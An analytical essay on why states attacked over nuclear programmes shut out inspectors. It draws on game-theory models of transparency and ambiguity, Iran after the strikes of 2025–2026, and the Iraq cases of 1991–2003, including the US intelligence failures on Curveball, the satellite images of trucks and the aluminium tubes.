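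The online magazine Responsible Statecraft suggested that Iran suspended cooperation partly out of concern that the agency's findings could show where materials and facilities had survived. An attacker could learn this without a leak, because the agency's quarterly reports on Iran go to its board, on which the United States sits, and usually become public within days. One of these reports included the agency's account of the traffic at the Isfahan tunnels. Even a bare statement that inspectors had found the uranium intact would show an attacker that the previous strikes had failed to destroy it.

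How much inspection data would help an attacker depends on what the attacker already knows. The United States and Israel needed little help from inspectors to find the main enrichment plants they hit in 2025. Inspection data would be more useful to them for locating material that Iran had moved or for checking what lay under a collapsed entrance. The security argument for withholding information is therefore strongest for the present location and condition of the highly enriched uranium, which is the information the agency most wants.

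### The transparency–security trade-off

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rival states seldom agree to limit weapons, although both would save money by doing so, because monitoring good enough to catch cheating often reveals too much other information.

In the model, state B may secretly arm, and state A wants to prevent it. In each period, B can invest in a weapon at cost *k*, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ. While B stays closed, A has only its own spies and satellites, and τ is low. If B admits inspectors, τ rises.

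A can offer B concessions in return for not arming. B will keep such a bargain if cheating would cost it at least as much as it could gain:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

S is the surplus that the bargain creates by sparing both sides the costs of arming and conflict, and the most that A can offer as a reward. W is the value of conflict to B once it has the weapon, V is B's payoff if A catches and punishes it, and δ is a discount for the future. The term in square brackets is the probability that B loses its reward, either because A detects a failed attempt or because a successful one becomes obvious.

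Suppose an attempt has a 10% chance of success. If satellites alone would catch 20% of failures, B has a 28% chance of losing its reward. If inspectors raise the detection rate to 80%, that chance rises to 82%. For any given temptation to cheat, there is a minimum τ at which B will comply, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

If inspectors learned only whether B was arming, the two states could always make a deal, however strong the temptation, because B would lose nothing by opening up until A was satisfied. But inspectors may also see how B defends a base or where its weak points are, which makes an attack more attractive to A. If what A could gain by attacking while B is open, plus what B could gain by shutting the inspectors out and arming, is more than peace is worth to the two together, no division of the benefits will keep both in the deal. This puts a maximum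 on τ, the security requirement. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum for τ is no higher than this maximum.

For historical evidence, Coe and Vaynman chose cases that cover different periods and weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. In 1932 the British Admiralty worried that inspectors might discover how low some of its stocks of war material had fallen. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union overcame a similar obstacle to a treaty on medium-range missiles. The United States dropped its demand for inspections anywhere at any time and proposed installing, at one production plant, a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of other missiles.

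An attack probably makes such a bargain harder to reach. The attacker needs more transparency, because its information is out of date and the surviving uranium could shorten the path to a bomb. The attacked state can safely reveal less, because the location of that uranium has become the most useful thing an enemy could learn. This trade-off can explain why an attacked state shuts inspectors out, but it does not give the state a right to do so. In the model, which leaves out legal duties, State B is free to accept or refuse inspectors, whereas Iran agreed to admit them decades ago.

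### Inspectors and intelligence services

In principle, a third party could remove the trade-off by examining everything and telling the rival only whether the state was complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that this works only if both sides trust the third party, and inspections in Iraq in the 1990s gave governments a reason for distrust.

The inspectors in Iraq worked for the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created after the 1991 Gulf War to oversee the country's disarmament. Ritter (2000), a former inspector, recounts in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* that they left in December 1998 and that the Council set up a successor to UNSCOM a year later. While the inspectors were at work, the United States was running a covert campaign to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. Drawing on earlier historical research, Coe and Vaynman write that the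 CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

The places inspectors most wanted to see were also the most sensitive for Saddam's survival. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal the weapons programmes, also protected him. In captured recordings, he and his officials discussed whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime, and almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to such sites. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Senior American officials, however, took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

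Iran can fairly cite this history as evidence that a hostile state may use an inspectorate for its own ends, but the history is weaker evidence about the IAEA today. UNSCOM borrowed many of its inspectors from governments, whereas the IAEA employs its own, and the intelligence gathered in Iraq concerned Saddam Hussein's security more than the location of nuclear material. Iranian leaders have reason to fear for their safety, since the strikes of February 2026 killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. But an inspector who counts fuel rods in a research reactor learns little about where those leaders are.

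Iran's most specific recent complaint concerns the two inspectors who took papers from Fordow to Vienna. At the end of an inspection on 14 May 2025, they kept some pages of the plant's design information that they should have returned to the agency's office at the site. The agency gave the pages back to the Iranian authorities on 26 May and wrote the next day that it regretted the oversight. On 14 August, Iran told the agency that the two inspectors had breached the safeguards agreement and that it objected to their continued designation.

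The IAEA replied that the pages described part of the plant's interior but did not compromise its security, and that confidentiality had not been breached. The agency was judging its own mistake, and the United States bombed Fordow less than a month after the pages went back. But nothing in the published record shows that the attackers saw them, and Iran objected only after the war. The incident shows that sensitive papers can leave a site through carelessness, but it is not evidence that inspectors were spying.

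By November 2026 Iran was newly worried about an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and it asked the agency to keep its work confidential. The reward could tempt an inspector, but it could equally tempt one of the many Iranians who know more. The agency had already said in August 2025 that it would discuss changing its inspection methods to meet Iran's security concerns, if the changes stayed within the safeguards agreement. Such changes could include tighter handling of documents, but only the United States and Israel could pledge not to bomb a site after inspectors had visited it.

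## Whether uncertainty deters another attack

Without such a pledge, a bombed state may decide that its best protection is *deliberate ambiguity*, which means leaving a rival unsure of its capabilities in order to deter an attack. An attack looks dangerous if the state might already have a nuclear weapon, and likely to miss its targets if nobody outside knows where the state keeps its uranium and equipment. Inspectors could answer both questions, so the state has to keep them away from whatever matters most. But the same doubt may frighten the rival into attacking.

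### When silence beats disclosure

In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) use a game between two leaders to argue for ambiguity. Player A leads a big power that everyone knows is well armed. Player B leads a small power that starts without advanced weapons but can invest in trying to acquire them. Only A knows how much it would gain by attacking B, while B alone knows whether its investment has succeeded and whether it is a normal leader or a "crazy" one, who might share the weapons with terrorists.

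A first sends B a tough or conciliatory message. B decides whether to invest, finds out whether it is armed, and admits or refuses inspectors. The inspectors never make mistakes about weapons, but they cannot tell what kind of leader B is. A then decides whether to attack.

Whether A attacks depends on its type. A dove would not attack even if B were unarmed, and a hawk would attack even if B were armed. An opportunist would attack an unarmed B but not one that was armed and probably normal, so doubt can deter only opportunists.

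If B's capabilities always come to light, opportunists and hawks will attack B when it is unarmed, so B is certain to invest in weapons unless they are very expensive. If B never admits inspectors, an opportunist has to allow for the chance that B is armed, and opportunists with little to gain from attacking hold back. B then gets some of the protection of a weapon without building one, so a normal B may invest less often.

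Uncertainty can deter an attack only if B stays silent even when it is armed, since otherwise its silence would show that it is unarmed. An armed B has a reason to stay silent, because revealing its weapons could provoke an attack. A crazy leader values the weapons more in peacetime, so he has more to gain by revealing them to prevent an attack. A would take the revelation as a sign that B's leader is crazy, and it fears weapons in such a leader's hands more than it fears fighting an armed B.

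Ambiguity gives only partial protection. When a normal B invests some of the time, the probability of attack must be just high enough to make investing and not investing equally attractive to it:

probability of attack = k / (σγ)

Here *k* is the cost of investing, σ is the probability that the investment succeeds, and γ is what the weapons are worth to B if A attacks. With invented values of *k* = 1, σ = 50% and γ = 10, A attacks 20% of the time. A attacks less often when the weapons are cheaper or more powerful, because A then thinks B is more likely to have them.

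Whether the big power, A, should want B to stay silent also depends on the cost of weapons. If they are so expensive that B would not build them even if A could see them, A gains nothing from ambiguity and the usual argument for inspections is right. If they are so cheap that B will probably build them anyway, at least some opportunists prefer inspections because they want to know when it is safe to attack. Between these extremes, every type of A is better off if B stays silent. Hawks and doves never need the inspectors' findings, which would not change their decision.

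B's own interest is less clear. Silence protects B from the weaker opportunists when it is unarmed, but if B is armed, silence exposes it to stronger opportunists, who would have held back had they known. Baliga and Sjöström show that either effect can be larger, so a small power that stays silent may benefit its rival and harm itself.

They also find that demanding inspections can encourage arming. In one equilibrium, some opportunists send the tough message, and B responds by always investing and admitting inspectors only if it becomes armed. Hawks and doves both send the conciliatory message to discourage B from arming. B can rely on that message only if few of the leaders who send it are hawks. With the invented figures above, hawks must make up less than a fifth of the two groups combined. A state whose rival has just bombed it will probably put the share higher and so distrust any conciliatory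 message.

An important limitation of the model is that A gains the same from attacking an unarmed B whether B is close to a weapon or has no programme at all. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that real programmes take several steps and that a state partway through may be vulnerable to a pre-emptive attack.

### When uncertainty invites an attack

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, focus on that vulnerable stage. They treat a weapons programme as an investment that could suddenly shift the balance of power. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and peace prevails. If the state can invest in secret, it may be tempted to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack even without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

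The two accounts differ on transparency partly because they address different moments. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, the inspectors report after B has learned whether it is armed. Debs and Monteiro consider what happens if the rival sees the decision to invest, while there is still time to stop the programme.

The attacker also has different reasons to fight in the two accounts. The opportunist in Baliga and Sjöström's game wants to attack a weak state and hesitates only because the state may be armed, so proof that it has no weapons removes the deterrent. In Debs and Monteiro's account, the attacker fears a future weapon, so the same proof is reassuring. A state choosing between silence and disclosure therefore has to judge why its enemy would attack. Iran's leaders might reasonably suspect the United States and Israel of both motives.

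Uncertainty about the future can also restrain an attacker, because a government that is unsure whether its rival is getting stronger has less reason to fight now. Many models of preventive war assume that states know when the balance of power is about to shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops this assumption and has states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. War is still possible, but models that ignore the uncertainty overpredict it.

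### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers can combine the two dangers. Suppose an attacker would gain 4 by striking a state that is still building a weapon, lose 20 by striking one that already has a weapon, and lose 1 by striking one with no programme. Holding back is worth zero. The target admits no inspectors, so the attacker must rely on its own estimates.

| What the target has | Payoff from attacking | Cautious estimate | Alarmed estimate |
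|---|---|---|---|
| A finished weapon | −20 | 10% | 2% |
| A weapon under construction | +4 | 50% | 60% |
| No programme | −1 | 40% | 38% |
| Expected payoff | | −0.4 | +1.62 |

With the cautious estimate, the attacker's expected payoff is (0.10 × −20) + (0.50 × 4) + (0.40 × −1) = −0.4, so it holds back. With the alarmed estimate, the payoff is (0.02 × −20) + (0.60 × 4) + (0.38 × −1) = +1.62, so it strikes.

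Suppose inspectors could reveal the truth. Attacking a state they found building a weapon would be worth +4 to the attacker, so silence protects that state as long as the attacker's estimate is cautious. A state with no programme would be safe if inspectors could prove it had none, because the attacker would lose 1 by attacking it. If it stays silent and the attacker is alarmed, it suffers an attack that inspections would have prevented. An armed state that stays silent runs the same risk, although the attacker would regret that war too.

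Most of the deterrence comes from the small chance that the state has a finished weapon. If the attacker puts that chance at 10%, it strikes only if it thinks the chance that the state is building one is above 58%. If the chance of a finished weapon falls to 2%, that threshold falls to 28%. If the chance of a finished weapon is above about 17%, the attacker never strikes, however likely it thinks construction is.

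A first attack can raise or lower these estimates. If the bombed state does not respond with a nuclear weapon, the attacker has some reason to think that it does not have one. As months pass without inspections, the attacker may come to think it more likely that the state is building a weapon, and also more likely that it has finished one. Secrecy therefore protects a state least when a rival thinks the state is working on a weapon but has not finished it.

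Hiding a programme's location can deter even an alarmed attacker. The gain of 4 assumes that the attack destroys the programme. If a miss means a loss of 1, the alarmed attacker strikes only if it has at least a 46% chance of hitting a programme that exists. A state could bring the chance below that level by moving its uranium and shutting out inspectors. But the attacker could bomb other targets, such as military bases or the country's leaders, and hiding the uranium does less to protect those.

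### Saddam Hussein's silence

After Iraq lost nearly all its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons capability in 1991, Saddam Hussein left other governments unsure whether he still had such weapons. The American government sent the Iraq Survey Group to look for them after the 2003 invasion, and the group's head, Charles Duelfer, presented its findings to the US Senate in 2004. According to RFE/RL, the group found that Saddam was deliberately ambiguous mainly to deter Iran, and that many senior Iraqi officers were themselves unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had the weapons. PBS (2004) reported Duelfer's view that Saddam wanted the world to think he had more than he did.

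The group's chapter *Regime Strategic Intent* explains why he might have wanted this. All senior Iraqi officials regarded Iran as the country's main enemy in the region. Saddam believed that chemical weapons had halted Iranian ground offensives in the war of 1980–88 and that missile attacks on Tehran had broken Iran's will to fight. He also thought that his weapons had deterred the American-led coalition from going further than freeing Kuwait in 1991. He said he worried less about American air strikes than about an Iranian land attack.

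The most direct evidence that Saddam valued doubt about his weapons comes from research by Woods, Lacey and Williamson, which Baliga and Sjöström quote. When Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, he "flatly rejected" a suggestion to remove all doubt about it, because he thought that doing so would embolden his enemies to attack.

But much of the evidence about Iran explains why Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, not why he would have pretended to have them in the meantime. The survey group also found that between 1998 and 2003 Iraqi leaders saw Iran as a long-term danger but thought the immediate risk was low. The army's chief of staff expected to detect the mobilisation that a large Iranian attack would require. Saddam chose to deal with Iran mainly through diplomacy.

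The interviews behind these findings also have weaknesses. Many of the former officials were in custody and feared prosecution, and some blamed people who were dead or had fled. The group could speak to only a few senior men about some parts of the weapons policy. It checked their statements against captured documents where it could, but a private motive such as bluffing Iran would leave little written evidence.

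Braut-Hegghammer (2020) offers a different explanation in *Cheater's Dilemma*. Iraq had cheated, and its leaders had to decide how much to admit. New admissions made the UN less likely to lift its sanctions, but continued denial also kept them in place. In this account, doubt could persist even if Saddam gained nothing from it.

Events in 1991 support her account. According to the Iraq Survey Group, inspections that year were unexpectedly thorough, and in July Saddam ordered his son-in-law Husayn Kamil to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons to conceal what Iraq had. Iraq kept no adequate record of the destruction and could not later prove that the weapons were gone, which prolonged the sanctions. One of Saddam's advisers, Amir al-Sa'adi, thought the decision had done Iraq as much harm as the invasion of Kuwait.

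Husayn Kamil fled to Jordan in August 1995, and Iraq admitted later that year that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. The new evidence of past weapons work weakened Iraq's case at the UN. Iraqi officials could reasonably conclude that each admission would only convince the inspectors that there was more to find.

Braut-Hegghammer adds that leaders and their subordinates had different interests and information. This principal–agent problem could have made full disclosure difficult even if Saddam had ordered it. Tariq Aziz, his former deputy prime minister, told the survey group that nuclear scientists heard only in general terms that their programme was over, and he inferred that they understood they should keep no documents or equipment. In a later talk, Braut-Hegghammer used newly available primary sources to describe disagreements within the Iraqi state over what to disclose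 and what to deny. Such disagreements would be less likely if everyone had been following a settled plan to bluff Iran.

The two accounts are compatible, but Braut-Hegghammer's better explains how the doubt arose. Iraq carried out the destruction of 1991 to hide a programme from inspectors, and Saddam could not easily undo its effects. His refusal to remove all doubt suggests that he later found the doubt useful. If so, he seriously harmed his own aims by preserving it, because the survey group found that his main goal from 1991 to 2003 was to end the sanctions while keeping his regime secure.

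Saddam also had to consider how two enemies would interpret the uncertainty about his weapons. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country facing one adversary that would attack if it looked weak and another that would attack if it seemed to be growing strong. Ambiguity can be the country's best choice, depending on how hawkish each adversary is and how good its intelligence is. Iran and the United States fit these roles fairly well. By late 2002, facing the prospect of an American invasion, Saddam had let inspectors back in, but Washington remained convinced that he was hiding weapons.

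It is hard to tell whether the doubt deterred Iran. Iran did not invade, but the war of the 1980s had left its army weak, and Iraqi leaders thought its readiness and morale were poor. The doubt also did not prevent a smaller attack in April 2001, when Iran fired more than 60 missiles at a base of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an Iranian opposition group in Iraq.

Doubt about Iraq's weapons did not prevent the American invasion, and it may have helped cause it. In a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, Debs and Monteiro argue that the main American motive was to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons, which Washington thought would bring a large and rapid shift in power. Other scholars disagree. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides the scholarship into a security school, which stresses fear of Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which argues that the United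 States wanted to preserve and extend its dominance. If the hegemony school is right, even complete proof of disarmament might not have prevented the invasion.

### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

Iran's nuclear programme was part of its deterrent before anyone bombed it. Grajewski (2025), in *Iran After the Battle*, called it the "shadow pillar" of the country's strategy, behind its missiles. Iran had a *threshold capability*, meaning it could have built a weapon fairly quickly if it had chosen to. A rival might hesitate to attack such a state for fear of prompting it to build one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) finds that Iran's capability failed to deter major attacks, first by Israel and later by the United States. From 2023 to 2025, Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew, although this correlation does not show that the programme was the only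 reason.

Partial openness had not protected Iran either. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* recounts that American intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that Iran was "not building a nuclear weapon". Iranian and American envoys were due to meet in Oman two days after the bombing began. But inspectors, still checking Iran's declared uranium, had reported a growing stock enriched close to weapons grade, and their reports may have alarmed Israel more than they reassured it.

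Soon after the strikes, outside observers described Iran's silence as a strategy. Al-Monitor's *Why Iran is embracing nuclear ambiguity after war with Israel* (2025) argued that Iran was increasing ambiguity to deter further attacks while keeping diplomacy open. Iran did more than keep inspectors out of dangerous buildings. According to Tirone, in *Iran shuts out nuclear monitors in tactics that recall Cold War*, its nuclear-safety regulators also stopped taking calls from the IAEA's emergency centre, with which they had been in continuous contact since the bombing began.

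Official statements offer less support for the idea. Iran International reported that Eslami, Iran's atomic energy chief, said Iran would ignore calls for oversight until it was settled how to respond to an attack on nuclear sites under the agency's monitoring. He was complaining about the agency's treatment of Iran and did not claim that uncertainty would protect the country. Grajewski wrote on 1 July 2025 that Iran's political and military leaders were still debating what the war meant, so they may not have had an agreed strategy when parliament's law suspending cooperation took effect the next day.

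Officials also said that the highly enriched uranium lay under rubble and that enrichment had stopped. A government that wanted its enemies to suspect a hidden bomb would have little reason to say either. But nobody could check the statements, and Iran might welcome the remaining doubt without admitting it. Iran could equally have refused inspections at the damaged sites to protect the uranium from another strike or to have something to trade, so the refusal alone is weak evidence that deterrence was the aim.

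Middle East Forum's *Iran’s Nuclear Ambiguity Falters as a Basis for Deterrence* argued that the strategy risked becoming irrelevant unless Iran restored its nuclear capability. This is plausible, because a state that might still have some uranium is less frightening than one that might have a usable weapon. But rebuilding would put Iran in the most exposed position in the worked example, where a state is building a weapon and its rival is fairly sure that it isn't finished.

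### What the attack of February 2026 shows

Any doubt Iran created by keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites did not deter the American and Israeli attack of February 2026, and may have helped to cause it. Rasanah's *Iran's Nuclear Dust Clouds US Radioactive Diplomacy* attributes the new campaign partly to American suspicion that the 2025 strikes had left some of the highly enriched uranium intact. This would fit Debs and Monteiro's account, but Rasanah is an institute in Saudi Arabia, a regional rival of Iran.

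The attackers' choice of targets also suggests they had wider aims. They killed Iran's Supreme Leader and did much less damage to nuclear sites than in 2025. If they wanted to weaken or overthrow the government, a complete account of the uranium might not have stopped them. But the same targets would also make sense if they were worried about the uranium and could not find or reach it. In that case, secrecy may have protected the uranium but not the country's leaders.

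The war is also a poor test of Baliga and Sjöström's argument, which depends on a real chance that the target is armed. The attackers probably thought it very unlikely that Iran had a finished weapon, since American intelligence had judged the year before that Iran was not building one, and Iran had not used one in June 2025. The case is better evidence about states whose enemies suspect they might be working towards a bomb, but even there it cannot show whether the attack would have come sooner if Iran had opened the damaged sites.

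By about June 2026, Western officials thought the risk of secret Iranian weapons work was higher than before the 2025 strikes, according to Yeshiva World's *Threat Of Iran Pursuing Nuclear Weapons Higher Now Than Before War*, which relays a Bloomberg report. They thought so mainly because outsiders could see so little of Iran's nuclear work. Such fears make a preventive attack more tempting unless officials also come to think Iran may have finished a weapon.

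They also give Iran something to bargain with. On 16 April, President Trump claimed that Iran had offered to hand over its enriched uranium, which he called "nuclear dust". Iran denied making the offer. His administration later wanted any agreement on reopening the Strait of Hormuz to include a formal Iranian pledge to forgo nuclear weapons.

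## Whether intelligence can replace inspectors: Iraq from 1998 to 2003

The White House rejected Bloomberg's report that the risk of secret Iranian weapons work had grown. According to the Greek news site Newsbomb, deputy press secretary Anna Kelly called it stupid to suggest that Iran was better able to build a bomb without working enrichment plants or military defences. The next day, 4 June 2026, President Trump said the US Space Force had about nine cameras trained on the ruined sites.

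People who prefer strikes to inspections rely on this kind of surveillance. They argue that an attacker only needs to notice renewed work in time to bomb it again, not to know how many kilograms of uranium its rival has. Satellites, intercepted messages and agents, they say, can be used without the rival's permission. Leeman's *Trump Warns Space Force Is Watching Iran’s Enriched Uranium* quotes Trump's version of this argument from May: "If anybody got near the place, we will know about it".

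In July, Trump made a similar threat about Pickaxe Mountain, an underground complex near Natanz, saying the United States would strike if it saw even a small amount of activity there. But he admitted that "nobody knows if they even are doing anything in Pickaxe", according to IANS's *Trump warns Iran over nuclear site activity* (2026).

The argument works best for uranium that Iran has already buried. *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) relays a CNN report, citing American intelligence sources, that by June Iran was collapsing tunnels and laying mines at the entrances. Trump said the material lay 80 to 100 metres down and that American troops would need one to two weeks and heavy equipment to get it out. If Iran needed nearly as long, it would struggle to hide the digging from satellites.

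But a satellite cannot show what was in a tunnel when Iran closed it. In February, two days after the IAEA raised the traffic at the Isfahan tunnels with Iran, new images showed no vehicles and two of the three entrances buried in soil, according to the Times of Israel's *Satellite images show all entrances to Iran’s Isfahan nuclear site* (2026). In January, Iran had also put up roofs at Isfahan, which the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, thought might conceal the recovery of equipment or rubble. Grossi told the Security Council on 27 October that the agency needed information and access to verify Iran's nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

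Analysts also have to know where to look. In November, the same institute drew attention to a previously unidentified underground site near Behjatabad, about 62 km from both the Isfahan complex and Pickaxe Mountain, where construction had been visible since December 2025. Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, quotes an analyst who thought it might be a missile base but said it was too early to tell. According to i24NEWS's *Satellite images reveal the rapid construction of an underground site in Iran* (2026), the images do not confirm a nuclear link.

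Governments may know more than they publish. Iraq is a better test of what they can learn without inspectors, because American forces later occupied and searched the country.

### How inspections in Iraq ended

Iraq reduced its cooperation with inspectors in stages and partly reversed course, and inspectors remained in the country until just before the United States and Britain bombed it in December 1998. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *December 16, 1998* gives a common account that simplifies this sequence, saying the two countries bombed Iraq after it stopped inspectors from working. Looser versions say Iraq threw the inspectors out.

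UNSCOM was responsible for inspecting Iraq's missiles and its chemical and biological weapons, and the IAEA for inspecting its nuclear programme. Deseret News' *Chronology of events in Iraq crisis* (1998) reports that in July 1998 the IAEA said it had no evidence that Iraq had nuclear arms, although its information on Iraq's past work was incomplete. That month, UNSCOM's experts concluded that they could not verify Iraq's declaration on biological weapons.

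On 3 August, Iraq's deputy prime minister told UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, to certify that Iraq had met its disarmament obligations. Butler said he could not, and the talks broke down. He still thought that UNSCOM could finish its work in a short time if Iraq disclosed everything, as he wrote in a letter to the Security Council (Butler 1998, *Report by the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission*).

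Two days later, Iraq halted cooperation. According to a UN chronology, it demanded that the Council lift the oil embargo, reorganise UNSCOM and move it to Geneva or Vienna. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported that Iraq refused an unannounced visit by IAEA inspectors on 6 August. UNSCOM then suspended inspections of new sites. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that in September the Council condemned Iraq's decision and put off its regular reviews of the sanctions.

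On 31 October Iraq also suspended UNSCOM's monitoring, according to Iraq News' *Iraq Suspends UNSCOM Monitoring*. In mid-November the United States and Britain set air strikes in motion but called them off when Iraq withdrew both decisions, as the Acronym Institute's *Military Strikes Narrowly Averted, Iraq-UN Crisis Remains Unresolved* (1998) describes.

The inspectors went back to work for about a month. On 15 December, the IAEA reported that Iraq had cooperated enough for the agency to do its job. Butler reported that Iraq had withheld documents and blocked some inspections. According to the Arms Control Association, Washington and London had ordered the attack two days before he reported, because they expected negative findings. Critics suspected that Butler had written his report to suit the Americans, which he denied. Both governments could already see that Iraq was obstructing him,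 so the early order does not prove the critics right.

Iraq had already restricted inspections, but the inspectors left on 16 December because an attack was coming. The bombing, Operation Desert Fox, began that day, lasted four days and hit about 100 targets. Iraq then refused to let the inspectors return until November 2002, almost four years later, citing among other things the spying through UNSCOM.

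### From missing information to a confident estimate

In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies set out their joint view of Iraq's weapons in a National Intelligence Estimate, most of which was wrong. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported on the failure in 2005. Its *Case Study* of Iraq traces how the agencies reached each judgement and compares it with what the Iraq Survey Group found after the invasion.

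The agencies had very few sources after 1998. A senior policymaker told the commission that intelligence on Iraq in that period "was running on fumes". The CIA had no agents of its own reporting on Iraq's nuclear, chemical or biological work, and in 2001 it had only a handful of Iraqi agents reporting on any subject. The United States had no embassy in Baghdad, and intercepted messages were nearly useless.

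The inspectors' departure only partly explains this. The agencies had recognised the limits of their collection by September 1998, while inspectors were still in Iraq. *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), a review by former intelligence officers for the head of American intelligence, adds that spy satellites and other sensors had concentrated on Iraqi air defences. Weapons programmes in Iran and North Korea had a higher priority than those in Iraq until late 2002.

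With little new evidence, analysts relied on what they had learned before the end of 1998. In 1997, they had estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a nuclear weapon, but they could not tell whether that period had begun. In 1999, they still had no specific evidence of renewed work, though they noted that Iraq had more opportunity for it with the inspectors gone. By December 2000, two years without inspectors had made them more worried, but they still did not think Iraq had taken major steps towards rebuilding the programme, and they were right.

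Chemical weapons were a harder problem because UNSCOM could not confirm everything Iraq said about what it had made, used and destroyed. In July 1998, its inspectors found an air force document that showed Iraq had used fewer chemical munitions against Iran than previously thought, so more might be left. By 1999, the agencies estimated that Iraq had between 10 and 100 tonnes of chemical agent.

Iraq's weapons were missing because it had secretly destroyed them in 1991, but without inspections the intelligence agencies had little chance of telling this apart from a hidden stockpile. In 2002, they estimated Iraq's stockpile at 100 to 500 tonnes. The lower figure had been the top of their previous range, and they based the upper one partly on the size of the stockpile before the 1991 war. The agencies acknowledged that they had "little specific information" about the stockpile, but their figures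 suggested that they knew roughly how large it was.

### The trucks in the satellite images

The estimate also stated that Iraq had made much of this stockpile in the previous year. The main evidence came from satellites, so the case is a direct test of the claim that overhead surveillance is enough.

From March 2002, analysts saw trucks moving material to and from ammunition depots. Some were distinctive tankers of a kind Iraq had used with chemical weapons in the 1980s. The analysts inferred that these trucks were carrying or supporting chemical weapons again. They also inferred from the number of shipments that Iraq's forces already had the weapons, and therefore that Iraq must have restarted production.

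Each inference depended on the one before. If each of the three had an 80% chance of being right when the previous one was right, the chance that all three were right would be about 51%. The commission found that the analysts had not carried the uncertainty from one step to the next, so the final judgement looked much firmer than it was.

The apparent increase in traffic may also have resulted from more frequent satellite photography. American imaging of suspected weapons sites in Iraq more than doubled in 2001 and 2002, and the United States expanded it again in March 2002, just when analysts began to notice more trucks. If trucks visit a depot one day in ten, 20 pictures taken on different days will show them about twice and 50 pictures about five times, even though the traffic is the same. Many analysts did not know that the United States was taking more pictures. One of the most suspicious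 sites, a barracks at Al Musayyib, had not been photographed regularly before, so they had no earlier record for comparison.

After the war, American image analysts looked again at Al Musayyib, using findings from the ground and interviews with its former commanders, and concluded that the activity was ordinary maintenance and supply. The commission noted that such trucks could have been carrying water or firefighting equipment, and an inspector could have checked by opening one.

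The same caution applies to traffic at Isfahan, but less to construction, because new roads and tunnel entrances stay in place between satellite pictures while a truck may drive away. In September 2026, *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more building work at Pickaxe Mountain than at any earlier time in the site's history. That increase is therefore more believable, although it still doesn't show what the tunnels are for.

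### The informants

Without inspectors, American intelligence relied on weak human sources for information about biological weapons. The most important was an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who claimed that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. He spoke to a foreign intelligence service, which would not let the Americans question him directly. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him without checking whether he was reliable, which its officers believed was the analysts' job.

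The analysts trusted Curveball partly because his story matched what they expected. Before he appeared, they had judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. In October 2002, they wrote with high confidence that it "has" them. Three other informants each provided one report that seemed to support him. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Another later took back his story. The CIA formally withdrew Curveball's reports only in May 2004.

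Analysts' mistaken belief in the mobile biological plants also strengthened their mistaken belief in hidden chemical weapons. A CIA analyst told the commission that "much of the CW confidence was built on the BW confidence". Analysts had also become unwilling to accept contrary evidence. Several informants said before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons, but intelligence officers treated this as disinformation.

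| Subject | Judgement of October 2002 | Iraq Survey Group's finding | Main evidence for the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Most agencies thought Iraq was rebuilding its programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if left unchecked | Iraq had not tried to rebuild it after 1991 | Aluminium tubes |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile plants | Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991–92, and there was no sign of mobile plants | Curveball |
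| Chemical | Iraq had 100–500 tonnes of agent and had restarted production | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stock in 1991, with no credible sign of later production | Satellite images of trucks |

The agencies were right that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the UN allowed. But the Arms Control Association reported that the commission called almost all their other judgements "dead wrong".

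### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgement failed for a different reason, since the information needed to correct it was already available. In 2001, the United States learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and it obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. The CIA thought the tubes were for the rotors of uranium centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were more likely for the bodies of 81-millimetre rockets.

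The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Yet the two main rocket analysts at the army's intelligence centre told the commission that they did not know the Iraqi rocket's dimensions. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency rejected the idea in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

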